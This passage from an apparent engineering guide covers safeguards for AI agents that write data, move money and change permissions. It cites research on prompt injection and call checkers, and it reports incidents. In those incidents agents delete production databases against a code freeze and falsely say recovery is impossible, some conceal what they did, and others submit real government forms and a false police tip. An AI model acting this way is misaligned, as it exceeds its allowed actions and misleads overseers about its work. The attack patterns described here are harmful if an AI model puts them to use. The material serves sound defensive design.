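The loss also varies between calls to the same tool. At the same p and e, human review would be worth its cost for any refund that could lose the shop more than $625, even though it isn't for refunds in general. The shop could send those few refunds to a supervisor and let software check the rest.

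Attackers also raise p for the tools that are worth the most to them, which moves `change_payout_account` further up the list. Because attackers can change p, a clean record from before an attack is weak evidence of what p will be during one, so a tool with a very large L deserves a gate even if its estimated p is tiny.

### Why harm from writes is harder to undo

The three top-ranked tools in the invented example all write. The common advice to gate write tools first has support beyond this example. A basic reason for it is that a mistaken write leaves something to repair, unlike most reads.

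Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 MCP tools from 20 servers by what recovery would take.

| Class | What recovery takes | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing to recover | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that nobody outside has seen changed | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A further action, at a limited and known cost, that leads to an acceptable result | 18 | 3.4% |
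| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside process, or effort without a clear limit | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | No recovery is possible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools with some effect, 115 (57%) fell into the irreversible class and 49 (24%) into the two classes that are easier to undo. This supports the view that writes are often hard to undo, but the difficulty varies a lot between tools.

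The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi made with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed a sample and rated 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The new rating matched the draft for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might already have seen a change and who could reverse it. The shares are therefore rough, and the draft may make the tools' changes look easier to undo than they are.

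Even with an undo command, a change may not be safely reversible. In the researchers' file tests, restoring a saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased edits someone had made since.

Ranking the shop's tools by reversibility alone would also give a poor result. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended message to an outsider as irreversible, but a change to access rights as only hard to recover. By that measure, sending a routine email about a parcel ranks above adding a new administrator. They acknowledge that reversibility can't replace a judgement of severity.

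*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) handles this better by grading twelve classes of action by consequence as well as reversibility. It rates drafting a memo for a person as fully reversible, writing a case note as reversible and moving funds as irreversible. Its reversibility rating for creating further agents or giving another agent credentials is "amplifying", because these actions make other actions possible. A shop could do the same by marking which of its tools give someone new powers.

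Sensitive reads are the main exception to this argument, and in some agents they belong first.

### Whether a write's arguments reveal the harm

Writes are also easier to check. A refund call includes the amount and the order, and a payout change includes the new account. Software can compare these with the shop's records before the call runs. A call to `get_customer_record` includes only a customer number, so it looks the same whether the agent will use the record to answer a question or send it to a thief.

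In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) tested a checker for an agent's tool calls. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and writes a plan listing the tools the task should need and any arguments the request determines, such as the recipient of an email. Ordinary code then compares each call with the plan.

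Shavit applied the checker to logged runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents for office work, messaging, travel and banking encounter hidden instructions. Of its 69 tools, 44 only read the user's data, 24 write or act on the outside world, and one fetches web pages. In the tests described here, calls to the 44 tools that only read user data skipped the check.

Without a defence, 45.7% of the attacks succeeded. Checking only whether each tool was in the plan reduced that to 9.6%, and checking the arguments as well reduced it to 4.3%. But the argument checks also raised the share of ordinary tasks with at least one flagged call from 8.8% to 25.4%, while the share that the checker blocked outright stayed at 8.8%.

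The method works only when the request determines the arguments. In 61% of the planned steps it didn't, so the checker accepted any value. The shop has the same problem with `grant_role`. Its gate can confirm that the account and the role exist, but the arguments don't show whether that employee should have the role. Checking that requires either a person who knows or a gate that looks up an approved request. Checkable arguments are therefore a stronger reason to put a software gate on refunds and payout changes than on permissions.

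Shavit also tried checking writes while letting local reads through. The strictest version of the checker then flagged 14% of harmless calls, down from 25%. Attack success stayed at 2.0%, but that figure is based on the first malicious call that isn't a local read, so letting local reads through could hardly change it. Attack success rose from 3.3% to 11.4% when counted from the first malicious call of any kind.

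Shavit argues that this rise can be ignored because an injected search of the mailbox does no damage until the agent sends the results somewhere, and the checker still examines the sending. All but two of the successful attacks in the test included a later write or outward call. That is good evidence that the argument holds for AgentDojo, but the benchmark's designers chose the attackers' goals, and other attacks might leak data in other ways. Letting web fetches skip the check as well raised attack success from 2.0% to 5.8%, because a web address can carry data out.

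All of these results come from replaying old runs of GPT-4o, which was easy to attack. They assume that the agent gives up when the checker stops a call, though a real agent might find another route. The same attack failed in all 20 of Shavit's runs on a newer model, GPT-5.2, so the checker had nothing to prevent. The percentages are therefore more useful for comparing policies than for predicting what a gate would achieve today.

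### Why "all writes" is too wide a first group

The remaining argument for gating writes first is that dangerous calls are rare, so gating them disturbs little work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the largest set of figures on this. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public interface in late 2025 and early 2026, and had its model Claude judge each call from the surrounding context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

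By contrast, action tools made up about two-thirds of the downloads that Stein counted. Stein judged tools rather than calls and used a different test, under which a tool that edits a file is an action tool even if a developer can restore the file in seconds. Still, the gap suggests that gating all writes first would cover many calls that are easy to undo.

The 0.8% figure won't hold for every agent. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people usually keep earlier versions of their files. Long coding sessions also make many calls, so a sample of calls over-represents them. The sample covers one company's models, and Claude couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't read the underlying data to check the labels, but it validated the method on internal data where possible.

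For a typical coding agent, the calls that are hard to undo are a much smaller group than all writes, but for a support agent like the shop's, that group may still be too large to gate first. In the invented figures, emails alone make up 8% of the shop agent's calls, and Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action. The shop therefore also has to consider how much harm a bad call could do.

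| First group for human review | Calls a month | Share of calls | Cost of review | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven write tools | 16,590 | 21.7% | $33,180 | $8,922 |
| Writes that are hard to undo (emails, refunds, payouts, roles and deletions) | 7,590 | 9.9% | $15,180 | $8,656 |
| Writes that are hard to undo and costly (payouts, roles and deletions) | 90 | 0.12% | $180 | $7,360 |

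Going from the last group to all writes would cost the shop another $33,000 a month and prevent about $1,560 more in losses.

OpenAI's practical guide reserves human oversight for sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions. But the checklist in its enterprise guide calls for an independent check before actions such as sending funds, changing records or contacting customers, which would cover nearly all the write calls the shop's agent makes. The shop can follow both guides if software does most of those checks. If a person had to do them all, the shop would need to review more than 500 calls a day.

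Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs gives some evidence of the trade-off beyond the example of an invented shop. They counted how often different gates would have requested approval in 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, taken from AgentDojo and a customer-service benchmark. A gate on all writes would have triggered 1,895 approval requests in 8,761 calls, and a gate on high-severity actions alone would have triggered 1,087. Of the 770 successful runs, 312 would have finished without an approval request under the narrower gate, compared with 118 under the wider one.

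The narrower gate also missed more attacks. Among 29 successful attacks that the researchers could trace to a particular action, it would have stopped nine for approval, while the gate on all writes would have stopped 18. The sample is small, and it counts each attack equally, whether the attacker wanted a bank transfer or a trivial message. Even so, the result is a reason not to gate only the most dangerous tools and leave the other writes ungated. The 11 attacks that both gates missed depended on fetching web pages, for which neither gate required approval.

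The shop should therefore start by having a person review role changes, payout changes and deletions. Soon after, it should add automatic limits on emails, refunds and address changes, so that a person doesn't have to review every call. It should protect reads of customer records before it has covered every write, because those reads carry more expected loss than deletions do.

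## Writing and deleting data

In the invented shop, deletions belonged in the first group for human review because each harmful one cost $4,000. They no longer belonged there once a backup cut that cost to $200. The cost of a bad write therefore depends partly on the type of change and partly on what the organisation set up beforehand.

### Adding, overwriting, deleting and submitting

Adding a record leaves the old data in place. If the agent attaches a note to the wrong ticket, someone can delete the note, provided the system logged which records the agent created. An addition is harder to undo if it triggers another action, as when a new order record prompts the warehouse to pack a parcel.

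An overwrite is hard to notice because the record still looks complete, and a wrong postcode looks much like a right one. The shop can make `update_address` far safer by saving the old address, the time and the agent's task number in a separate table before each change. It can then undo a mistake by copying one value back.

People tend to notice a deleted record sooner if they use it often. Many databases have a cascade rule, so deleting a customer also deletes the linked addresses, baskets and reviews. To undo that, an engineer has to restore all the linked records with their original ID numbers, or the links between them will break.

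Publishing something or submitting it to an outsider also adds a record, but in a system that belongs to someone else. If the shop sends a form to a tax office and then deletes its own copy, the tax office still has the original. The shop can only ask the office to disregard it.

### What makes a change reversible in practice

A backup makes a change reversible only if it can be restored. It may be out of date because the nightly job stopped months ago, or incomplete because the job skips a table that someone added last year. The only good evidence that a backup works is a recent restore from it, which also shows how long the restore takes. The backup must also be stored where the agent's credential can't access it. A live second copy of the database doesn't count as a backup, because it repeats every deletion within seconds.

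Whether a backup can undo a mistake also depends on how soon someone notices it. Suppose the shop keeps nightly backups for 14 days. If the agent overwrites a batch of addresses and nobody notices for 20 days, every remaining backup contains the wrong addresses. A more obvious mistake can therefore be easier to repair, even if it is larger. If the agent wipes the whole database, the website stops working and someone looks for the backup that evening.

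Meanwhile, other systems act on the bad data. If the warehouse prints a label with the wrong address and ships the parcel, correcting the database won't bring it back. A mailing service that copies the customer list each night will drop any customers the agent deleted, and may not restore their preferences when the shop adds them back. For each write tool, the inventory should list the systems that copy the data and how soon they do it. If the warehouse collects addresses every hour, the shop has at most an hour to correct a wrong address before the warehouse receives it.

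### Two deleted production databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software executives, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a database command anyway and wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. Lemkin posted the agent's messages on X as events unfolded.

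The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not recover the data, but he tried one and it worked. A model can produce an answer like that without checking anything, so the storage system itself is the place to find out whether data can be recovered.

The same caution applies to an agent's account of what it did. At last count, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overstepped and also acted to conceal what it had done or avoid detection. None of the agents took effective steps to erase the evidence from their transcripts or other logs. Logs are therefore a better guide than the agent's explanation, at least in the cases found so far.

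Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and Masad said the company was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separate databases would have stopped the deletion, because an agent working on the app's code would have held a credential only for the development database. The freeze failed because it existed only as an instruction to the model. An enforceable freeze removes the agent's write permission until a person restores it.

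The second case comes from a published account by Alexey Grigorev, who runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free data courses. In February 2026 he was setting up a new website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases and keeps a "state file" of everything it manages. Grigorev had left the state file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of things that already existed. He asked the agent to clean them up. During the cleanup the agent loaded the old state file, which described the live course platform, and ran Terraform's command to destroy everything listed there.

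The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see from his own account and restored the data about a day later.

Test credentials would have helped less here, because the cleanup took place in the cloud account that held the live platform. Terraform can list what a command will destroy before running it, and someone expecting a few duplicates would have noticed the production database on that list. Amazon's database service also has a deletion-protection setting, which would have blocked the deletion until someone switched it off. Grigorev afterwards turned that protection on, moved backups outside Terraform's control, set up an automatic test of restoring them, and stopped letting the agent run destructive commands.

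Neither man had asked for a database to be deleted, so a filter on the user's request would have found nothing to block. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (Shlomov, Shoham and colleagues, 2026) shows the difference between filtering requests and checking the agent's code, using an agent built at IBM. A user types "delete every contact in CRM" (the customer database), and a filter on requests ends the task before the agent receives it. In the next scene, an attacker's reworded request gets past that filter, and the agent writes code to delete a database. A second check scans the code for calls to sensitive tools, finds one and waits for a person to confirm.

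This is a staged demonstration. Shlomov and colleagues tested how many ordinary business tasks the agent completed with and without the policies, so their results don't show how often the policies stop harmful deletions. The design of the second check still makes sense, because it examined what the agent was about to run and would have had something to catch in both real cases.

### Forms that nobody can recall

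Agents can also do lasting harm by adding a record. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude models under test had submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have. Some of the cases in the report involved sites run by US federal, state and local agencies. The company notified each agency and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations. It judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

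The causes were ordinary. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real site and submitted the real form. In a different test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but it submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

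A State Department official separately confirmed 20 visa applications from an Anthropic model, none of which the department processed. Two reports date one application to May 2026 but disagree about the other 19. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a commentary piece, dates them to August 2025. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report that credits the Washington Post, dates them to August 2026. If the earlier date is right, about 14 months passed before Anthropic told the department.

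The best-documented submission is a false murder tip. On 18 July 2026, Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*, the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. Based on the transcript, Anthropic believes the model was producing sample content and was not trying to deceive anyone, but says its view may change.

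The police site's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, flagged the tip, so no investigator received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". If the tip had passed the filter, detectives might have spent those weeks looking for a man who didn't exist, and Anthropic's message in October would have come too late to prevent it.

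A gate for this kind of write has to act before the browser sends the form. Browsers usually fetch a page with a GET request and send a completed form with a POST request. The software around the agent can let it read widely but refuse POST requests to any site outside an approved list. With only the practice site on that list, the research model could have opened the real government form but not sent it. Some sites send forms by GET and others use POST for harmless searches, so engineers have to test the rule on the sites the agent uses.

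Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also built tools to detect and block these actions, and Search Engine Journal reports that they stopped all the disclosed cases in a test. The tools need to pass that test, but Anthropic already knew about those cases when it ran the test, so the result is weak evidence of what the tools would miss. The disclosure also doesn't include how often agents send forms they shouldn't.

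### Checks for a call that changes data

The easiest check is to give the agent separate credentials for test data and production data. Most development work needs only the test credential. When a task needs production access, the agent can receive a credential for that task alone; OpenAI recommends credentials that expire quickly and work for a single task and resource. The production password must not be in a file the agent can open, because the agent may find it and use it. The test system must also have its own connections to outside services, because a test copy of the shop that uses the real mail server will send real emails.

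The gate can preview a call before it runs in production. For a deletion, it uses the model's filter, the condition that selects the rows, to count and list the matching rows without deleting them. The preview should show the count, a few sample rows and any linked records that a cascade would delete. The gate should also save the list of matching rows for the later deletion to use, because applying the filter again may delete rows that began to match after the person looked at the preview.

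A row limit does the same job without a person. The database can enforce it inside a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect all together or not at all. The software runs the deletion in a transaction and checks how many rows it affected. If the number is within the limit, the software commits the change. Otherwise, it cancels the transaction and the rows stay as they were. For very large tables, counting the rows first is better, because a huge deletion can block other users even if the software later cancels it.

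The shop can set the limit from its logs. Its agent deletes about 30 customer records a month, so a limit of 20 per call would rarely block normal work. The shop also needs a daily limit, say 40, because a model whose call is refused may split the job into smaller calls.

Snapshots and delayed deletion both let a bad call through but keep the old data. To take a snapshot, the software can copy just the affected rows and their linked records before the change, which is much quicker than copying the whole database. A snapshot protects against overwrites as well as deletions. If the software can't save the copy, it should refuse the call. Restoring the copy can still erase later edits, as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

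With delayed deletion, the tool only marks a record as deleted. The record disappears from searches and the website, and a scheduled job erases it after, say, 30 days. Until then, removing the mark undoes the deletion. The agent must not be able to run the scheduled job or shorten the wait. European data protection law generally gives an organisation one month to act on a person's request for erasure, and a 30-day wait uses up nearly all of that time. The shop could use a shorter wait for those requests, with a person confirming each one.

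The last check deals with repeated calls. Suppose the database makes a change the agent asked for, but the reply gets lost, so the agent sees an error and tries again. If the call named 12 particular records to delete, the retry has no effect, but if it was "delete the 12 oldest records", the retry deletes another 12. Retrying a call that adds records creates duplicates.

The usual remedy is a request number that stays the same across retries. The receiving system stores each number with its result, and if the same number arrives again, it returns the stored result without repeating the action. The agent's software should assign the number, because a model might invent a new one for each attempt. An outside website won't recognise the shop's numbers, so for web forms the gate has to count submissions itself and allow one per task. That would have limited Haiku 4.5 to one mistaken submission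 in the test where it sent several. OpenAI includes runaway repetition among the failures to test for, with execution limits that the software can enforce.

### A deletion that matches 12,000 rows

Suppose an engineer at the shop asks an internal agent to delete 12 test accounts from the live customer database. The test accounts have addresses at the shop's own email domain and have never placed an order. The model should write a filter with both conditions, but it leaves out the email domain:

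`DELETE FROM customers WHERE order_count = 0`

The filter matches 12,000 accounts. Twelve are the test accounts, and the other 11,988 belong to people who registered but haven't bought anything yet. The call uses the right tool, the engineer is entitled to request it and the command is valid, so a gate that checked only those things would allow it.

| Only check in force | What happens | Harm to real customers |
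|---|---|---|
| None | The database deletes 12,000 accounts | 11,988 accounts gone |
| Test credential | The call changes only the test copy | None, but the 12 accounts remain in production |
| Preview | The engineer expects 12, sees 12,000 and cancels | None, if the engineer reads the number |
| Limit of 20 rows per call and 40 per day | The gate refuses the call | None at first; up to 40 accounts a day if the agent splits the job |
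| Snapshot | The deletion runs, and the software has saved the rows | 11,988 accounts missing until an engineer restores them |
| Delayed deletion | All 12,000 accounts disappear from view | 11,988 accounts missing until someone removes the marks; permanent after 30 days |

The row limit is the strongest single check for this mistake because it works even when the engineer is distracted. Delayed deletion would let one command restore the 11,988 accounts. Without it or another copy of the data, repairing them would take about 2,000 hours if staff needed ten minutes to rebuild each one by hand.

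But the 30-day deletion delay may run out before complaints reach the shop, because these people have never bought anything and many won't try to log in for months. The shop needs an alert that compares each day's deletions with the usual number. That number is about one, so 12,000 would stand out within minutes.

A small mistake is harder to catch. If the filter matched the wrong 12 accounts, the row limit would allow the call, the daily alert would not trigger, and a preview that showed only the number would look correct. The engineer would have to see the email addresses to notice the mistake, and the preview can list all 12. If the engineer approved the list without reading it, the shop could still recover the accounts from the snapshot or during the 30 days, once a customer reported a missing account.

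## Moving money

The shop can restore a deleted record from its own copy, but once money reaches someone else's account, the shop depends on the recipient, a bank or a card company to get it back. Most of the protection for payment tools therefore has to work before the payment is sent, and how strict it should be depends on the kind of payment.

### How far each payment can be recovered

| Kind of payment | Ways to get the money back | Who usually bears the loss |
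|---|---|---|
| Refund to a customer | Ask the customer to return it | The shop |
| Purchase by card | Return the goods, or dispute the charge with the card issuer | The buyer, the seller or the card issuer, depending on the dispute |
| Bank transfer to a known supplier | Ask the supplier to repay it or take it off the next invoice | The payer, until the supplier agrees |
| Change of payee details | Restore the old details before the next payment; after that, ask the bank to try to recall the transfer | Usually the payer, who still owes the real payee |
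| Cryptocurrency transfer | Ask the recipient to send it back | The sender |

The details vary by country, bank and contract, but the recipient matters in every row. A supplier that receives the same payment twice will normally give a credit because it wants to keep the customer, while a thief will move the money on within hours. Limiting a tool to known recipients therefore makes theft harder and recovery more likely. For refunds, the shop can let the tool pay only the card that paid for the order, so someone with a stolen login can't send the money to another card.

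Cardholders can dispute a purchase, but it is unclear how well the dispute process works when an agent made it. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) quotes Laurence Booth, head of the payments company Trust Payments, who says UK dispute rules largely assume that a person makes and authorises the purchase. If an agent has its owner's permission to buy a laptop and buys the wrong one, the charge is neither clearly authorised nor clearly fraudulent.

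American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover some of these losses "in the future". To qualify, the customer must have used a registered agent that sent the company authenticated proof of what the customer wanted. The customer must also try to return the goods first. Claims may fail if the request was subjective, such as asking for the "best" television. The company hasn't yet published full terms, so customers can't count on this protection when deciding how much an agent may spend.

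Cryptocurrency is the hardest to recover because usually no bank or card company can reverse a completed transfer. An agent that can send cryptocurrency needs tighter limits than one that can spend the same amount by card.

### Changing a payout account

`change_payout_account` determines where later payments go, though it moves no money when it runs. Suppose the shop owes a seller $15,000, and an attacker posing as the seller persuades the support agent to replace the bank details. On payment day the seller is an approved payee and the sum matches the sales records, so every check passes and the attacker receives the $15,000. The shop still owes the seller, so it will probably have to pay twice.

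The gate therefore has to apply to the change of payout details. The shop should confirm the change through a phone number or email address that it held before the request arrived. It can't rely on anything said in the conversation, because the attacker is the one talking. An attacker who has the seller's login may replace the contact details first, so the software should also refuse payout changes for, say, 14 days after anyone edits them.

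Another safeguard is to hold the first payment to a new account for a few days and notify the seller at the old address. The wait will annoy honest sellers who have switched banks, but it happens only once per switch. Adding a payee needs the same care, because a list of approved payees offers no protection if the agent can add names to it.

### Limits on one payment and on the total

The simplest payment check is a maximum amount. If the shop sets it at $100, a misplaced decimal point can't turn a $90 refund into a $9,000 one. But the maximum doesn't stop repeated refunds.

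Suppose an attacker gets the agent to issue 50 refunds of $90 in an afternoon. Each is below $100, so all of them pass and the shop loses $4,500. With an added limit of $1,000 a day, the first 11 refunds pass, for a total of $990. The twelfth would bring the total to $1,080, so the gate refuses it and the 38 that follow. The shop loses $990 instead of $4,500.

The shop's agent issues 1,500 refunds a month, or about 50 on an ordinary day. If the average refund is $30, honest refunds come to $1,500 a day, and a daily limit of $1,000 on the whole shop would turn customers away by mid-afternoon. The shop could instead apply the $1,000 limit to each customer and each receiving card, and set a higher limit, perhaps $3,000, on the total. The higher limit would cap how much an attacker with many stolen accounts could take in a day.

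If the count resets at midnight, an attacker could take $990 at 11.55 p.m. and another $990 ten minutes later. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours prevents this, but a patient attacker can still take $990 every day, or $29,700 in 30 days. The system therefore also needs a monthly limit, or an alert when a customer's refunds stay close to the daily limit.

The total also has to include payments still in progress. If today's total is $900 and two copies of the agent each ask to refund $90 at the same moment, both may read $900 and go ahead, taking the total to $1,080. To prevent this, the software reserves the amount before sending the payment and releases the reservation if the payment fails.

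OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and gives payment thresholds as an example. In the shop, that means keeping the count in the payment system. A count kept in the agent's own software would miss refunds that the agent issued through the administration website or that another agent issued.

### What a fixed refund rule can guarantee

Amount limits are guesses about what is normal, unless they are taken from the sale itself. In his January 2026 post *Agent Safety is a Box*, Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on safety and policy for agents, gives the example of a policy that limits each order to one refund, no larger than the original purchase price. He argues for enforcing rules like this in a "box", a fixed layer of software outside the agent.

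Capping an order's total refunds at its price lets the shop work out the largest possible loss without knowing anything about the model. A $90 order can never produce more than $90 in refunds, whatever the model does. Testing the model could only show that it behaved well on the cases someone tried.

The rule and the daily limit stop different attacks. The table shows what the shop would lose to 50 bad refunds of $90, depending on whether they are all for the same order.

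| Rule in force | 50 refunds on one $90 order | One refund on each of 50 $90 orders |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per refund | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| $100 per refund and $1,000 a day | $990 | $990 |
| Brooker's rule | $90 | $4,500 |
| Brooker's rule and $1,000 a day | $90 | $990 |

Brooker's rule strictly limits refunds, but the limit can be high. If customers have $180,000 of orders still open to refunds, the rule alone only prevents the agent from refunding more than $180,000. It also doesn't check whether a customer deserves the refund. Someone who received a parcel but claims otherwise gets the money back if the model accepts the claim.

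The gate has to take the order's price and any earlier refunds from the order database. If it accepted a price that the model had filled in, a wrong price would permit a wrong refund. The gate can check some rules from the call and the caller's identity alone, such as Brooker's sample policy, which lets one named user call the refund tool if the amount is below 500.

The limit of one refund per order may also be too strict. A customer who returns one shirt this week and another next week needs two refunds on the same order. The shop can allow several refunds without raising its maximum loss, as long as they total no more than the purchase price.

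The guarantee holds only if every refund passes through the gate. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in an environment that can send network traffic only to a gateway, which applies the policy. The post promotes AWS products that work this way, but the shop could get the same effect by giving only the gateway a credential that can issue refunds.

### Allowed payments that nobody authorised

An amount limit would not have stopped OpenAI's invoice agent from renewing a subscription, because the price was within the limit. OpenAI says an employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and ask someone, while ordinary payment software would stop because a renewal isn't in its rules. Lowering the agent's limit wouldn't help much, because a limit low enough to catch a cheap subscription would also stop many routine invoices.

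With matching, the software pays an invoice only if it finds an approved purchase order for the same supplier with enough money left on it and, for goods, a record that they arrived. The renewal has no purchase order, so the gate would hold it. The software should also compare the bank details on the invoice with those on file, since an attacker may copy a real order number onto a false invoice. It should mark each paid invoice so that the agent can't pay it twice.

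Visa began a live pilot of a similar idea in October 2026 with BILL and Billtrust, whose software handles company payments. An agent pays invoices through suppliers' websites, using a payment credential instead of a shared login. The controls tie each payment to a specific invoice and to the instruction the buyer approved. The pilot shows that such matching is feasible, but there is little evidence of how well it works because the companies have announced the design without error rates.

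A payment that matches nothing can go to a second approver. The approver should be someone other than the person who requested the payment, because an employee fooled by a false invoice will approve the payment too. The approver needs to see the payee, the account, the amount and the reason the match failed. The approval should cover only that payment and expire after a day or so, and the agent has to ask again if it changes the amount or the account.

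The agent's authority to pay should expire as well. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people open permissions to solve one problem and then forget to close them. He expects "a lot of horror stories" before providers offer automatic timeouts. The shop can act before then by giving the invoice agent a payment credential that stops working at the end of each payment run.

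### How many payment tools agents have

In the study of tools on public MCP servers, Stein found 47 servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. That is a 34-fold rise, but the number of public tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over the same period. Payment tools seem to have grown about as fast as public tools overall, though the comparison is rough because the first figure is for servers and the second is for tools.

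A language model sorted the servers by how far they can take a payment without help.

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | Show payment information, such as invoices or past transactions |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link that someone else must act on |
| 3 | Execute a payment through a company such as Stripe or PayPal |
| 4 | Execute a payment directly, for example on a blockchain |

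Six people who checked the payment labels agreed with the model 83% of the time (kappa 0.42), so individual ratings are unreliable, but the scale is still useful for an organisation's own inventory. Moving a tool from level 3 to level 2 puts another decision between the agent and the money. At level 3, the payment company can apply its own limits, whereas at level 4 the organisation may have only the limits it built.

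Stein found a trend towards level 4 tools for cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators because these payments get less oversight and are harder to reverse. The count was part of a trial monitoring project with the UK's financial authorities, within a wider collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England. The count gives the authorities an early signal of where to ask questions. For example, a tool for using a Coinbase cryptocurrency wallet appeared on GitHub in January 2025, some months before the company announced a wallet for agents on its website. The method can't measure how much money agents move, and it misses private tools that banks build for themselves.

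There is little evidence of actual losses. Stein cites reports that criminals have manipulated agents into transferring cryptocurrency worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, but doesn't say how the transfers happened or whether anyone recovered the money. These reports are enough reason to take the risk seriously, but not enough to estimate p, the chance that a given payment call is harmful.

### Recording what the buyer agreed to

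A person's click on "buy" is evidence of consent. An agent that buys while its owner is asleep leaves no such evidence, so payment companies are building schemes to provide proof of consent.

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It records consent in mandates, which are documents digitally signed so that any later tampering can be detected. A checkout mandate covers what to buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how to pay and goes to the companies that process the payment.

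Suppose someone wants to buy two concert tickets for at most $300 as soon as they go on sale. The buyer signs "open" versions of both mandates, which specify the tickets, the budget and the card to use. When the agent finds tickets for $280, it produces "closed" versions tied to that exact purchase and amount. The merchant and the card companies can check the closed mandates against the buyer's limits, so they would see that a $400 charge is over budget. If the buyer is present, they can approve the final purchase instead.

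Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a format for proving what the buyer approved. It links the user to a cryptographic key and shows each company only the details it needs, according to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. A merchant and a card issuer can then settle a dispute from the same evidence without relying on the agent developer's private logs.

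American Express published its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October 2026. The customer approves instructions, such as a merchant and a maximum budget, and the agent receives a payment credential to use in place of the card number. According to ABC Money, the card issuer learns what the customer authorised before the agent buys anything. The issuer can therefore refuse a purchase outside the instructions, so the record of those instructions can serve as a gate as well as evidence.

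All these schemes have difficulty enforcing a total budget. If an agent may spend $500 across ten merchants, each merchant sees only its own sale. In September 2026, EMVCo, the body that manages technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework proposing a shared service where companies involved in a payment could look up what the customer had authorised and track it over time. This is the same problem as the shop's daily limit, except that the count has to be shared among companies that don't share a database.

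Most of this was still at an early stage in late 2026. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, which will continue to develop it as a standard. The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that AP2's latest version, 0.2, still has a pre-release number. AP2 began with cards, and real-time bank transfers are on its roadmap. The American Express framework had no live integrations when it appeared. Visa said in November that more than 140 participants had joined a programme in which merchants and payment companies test purchases by agents.

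The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live purchase in which an agent bought a cup of coffee and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent recorded the customer's consent. In a Singapore pilot, a business set spending limits for its own agent, and the system enforced them when the agent paid. But Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, said the market was in its "early days", with volumes growing weekly but not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

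These schemes are mainly for agents that buy things. They would help the shop if customers' agents started ordering from it, or if it gave an agent a company card. They don't cover refunds or changes to a seller's bank details made by the shop's support agent, so the shop still needs its own gates for those.

A signed budget also doesn't ensure a good purchase. A mandate for any television under $800 would permit an unsuitable one at $700. In November 2026 Visa published a test in which 22 models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. The models had to ask what the customer needed, and buy nothing if nothing suited. They failed 42.8% of the runs and bought something in 54% of those failed runs, or about 23% of all runs. Some of those purchases may have suited the customer by luck, since a model also failed if it bought without asking enough. The test also left out checkout and payment,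 and Visa sells services for this market.

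## Changing permissions

A wrong payout account puts the next payment at risk, so the shop can estimate the loss. The harm from a permission change is harder to estimate because the change may do no harm itself but lets later calls do more, and it stays in effect after the agent's task ends.

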